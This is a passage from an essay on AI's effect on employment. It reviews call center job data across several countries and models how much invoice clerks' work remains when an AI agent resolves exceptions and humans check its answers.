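Gartner (2026) predicted in October that by 2029 companies would rehire 30% of the employees they had dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost, unless they planned their workforce better. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had already reversed such decisions. Even if this is correct, companies would not rehire the other 70%.

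### Call center employment

Call centers offer some evidence about jobs, because their staff handle both routine questions and exceptions, and companies have already given part of the work to chatbots. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest.

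The decline in call center employment began in high-income countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center employment had risen and fallen with other office employment until ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other office employment has kept growing. That comparison is the best evidence that AI is responsible, because a general downturn would have affected both. It cannot rule out other causes specific to call centers, such as customers' preference for apps.

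Other sources report growth. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that full-time employment in contact centers and related business services in the Philippines rose to 1.68 million, by the industry association's count. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg) also describes rapid growth in overseas call centers. Companies may be moving jobs to cheaper countries while needing fewer people in total. The Philippine figure also covers back-office work that Revelio Labs does not count as call center jobs. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the industry's employment growth is slowing while its revenue continues to rise.

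Jamaica shows how hard it is to find the cause of a decline in employment. Outsourcing employment there fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). The head of the industry association blamed low productivity, Hurricane Melissa and a shortage of skilled workers. The association wants to attract foreign clients, so it has reasons not to mention AI, but the hurricane did hit Jamaica.

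A fall of 5.3% in roughly two and a half years is about 2% a year, which is slow compared with the improvement in the models. One would expect that pace if companies mostly leave jobs unfilled when people quit. Revelio Labs reports larger plans. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%.

### How much labor would remain

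The invoice office shows how much the clerks' work could shrink. Before any automation, its 2,000 monthly exceptions took 40,000 of the clerks' 72,000 minutes. Suppose software now handles all the routine invoices without help, an agent resolves some of the exceptions, and a clerk checks each of the agent's answers. Clerks settle the remaining exceptions in 20 minutes each, as before.

| Exceptions the agent resolves | Time per check | Clerks' time per month | Share of original labor |
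|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40,000 minutes | 56% |
| 25% | 5 minutes | 32,500 minutes | 45% |
| 50% | 5 minutes | 25,000 minutes | 35% |
| 90% | 5 minutes | 13,000 minutes | 18% |
| 100% | 5 minutes | 10,000 minutes | 14% |
| 90% | 1 minute | 5,800 minutes | 8% |

When the agent resolves 50% of exceptions, clerks spend 20,000 minutes on the cases it leaves and 5,000 checking its work, so improving the agent would save the most time. Once it resolves 90%, checking time is the main limit on the pace, taking 9,000 of the remaining 13,000 minutes. Resolving every exception would then save only 3,000 minutes, while cutting each check from 5 minutes to 1 would save 7,200.

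The table understates the remaining labor if the agent resolves the easy cases first. Suppose half of the exceptions take a clerk 10 minutes each and the other half take 30. If the agent resolves only the easy half, 49% of the original labor remains instead of 35%.

Programmers may have reached the point where checking matters most. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report on a study in which human review "absorbed" the efficiency gains from coding agents, so companies produced more code without finishing more software.

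Clerks can check faster if the agent attaches its evidence, but checking fewer answers saves more time. Suppose the agent resolves 90% of each kind of exception, and the office stops checking a kind after 300 cases in a row without an error, which meets the 1% target used earlier. As before, the 83 kinds range from 400 cases a month to about five.

Clerks start out doing 18% of the original labor. After about eight and a half months, the ten most common kinds of case have passed, and the clerks' share has fallen to 11%. After two years, 28 kinds have passed and the share is about 8%. The share falls because the office has collected enough evidence to trust the agent with more kinds of case, not because the agent has improved.

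Frequent new models could slow this down. If the office switched models every six months and restarted the count each time, only seven kinds would ever pass. The clerks' share would never fall below about 12%, and it would return to 18% after every switch.

The office could avoid most of that delay by keeping the files of exceptions whose correct outcome it knows. It could run a new model on a few thousand of them in a day and check its answers against the known outcomes. This works when the documents settle the case, as with the swab kits, but less well for the missing desks, because the model would have to phone the dock, where nobody will remember a delivery from last spring.
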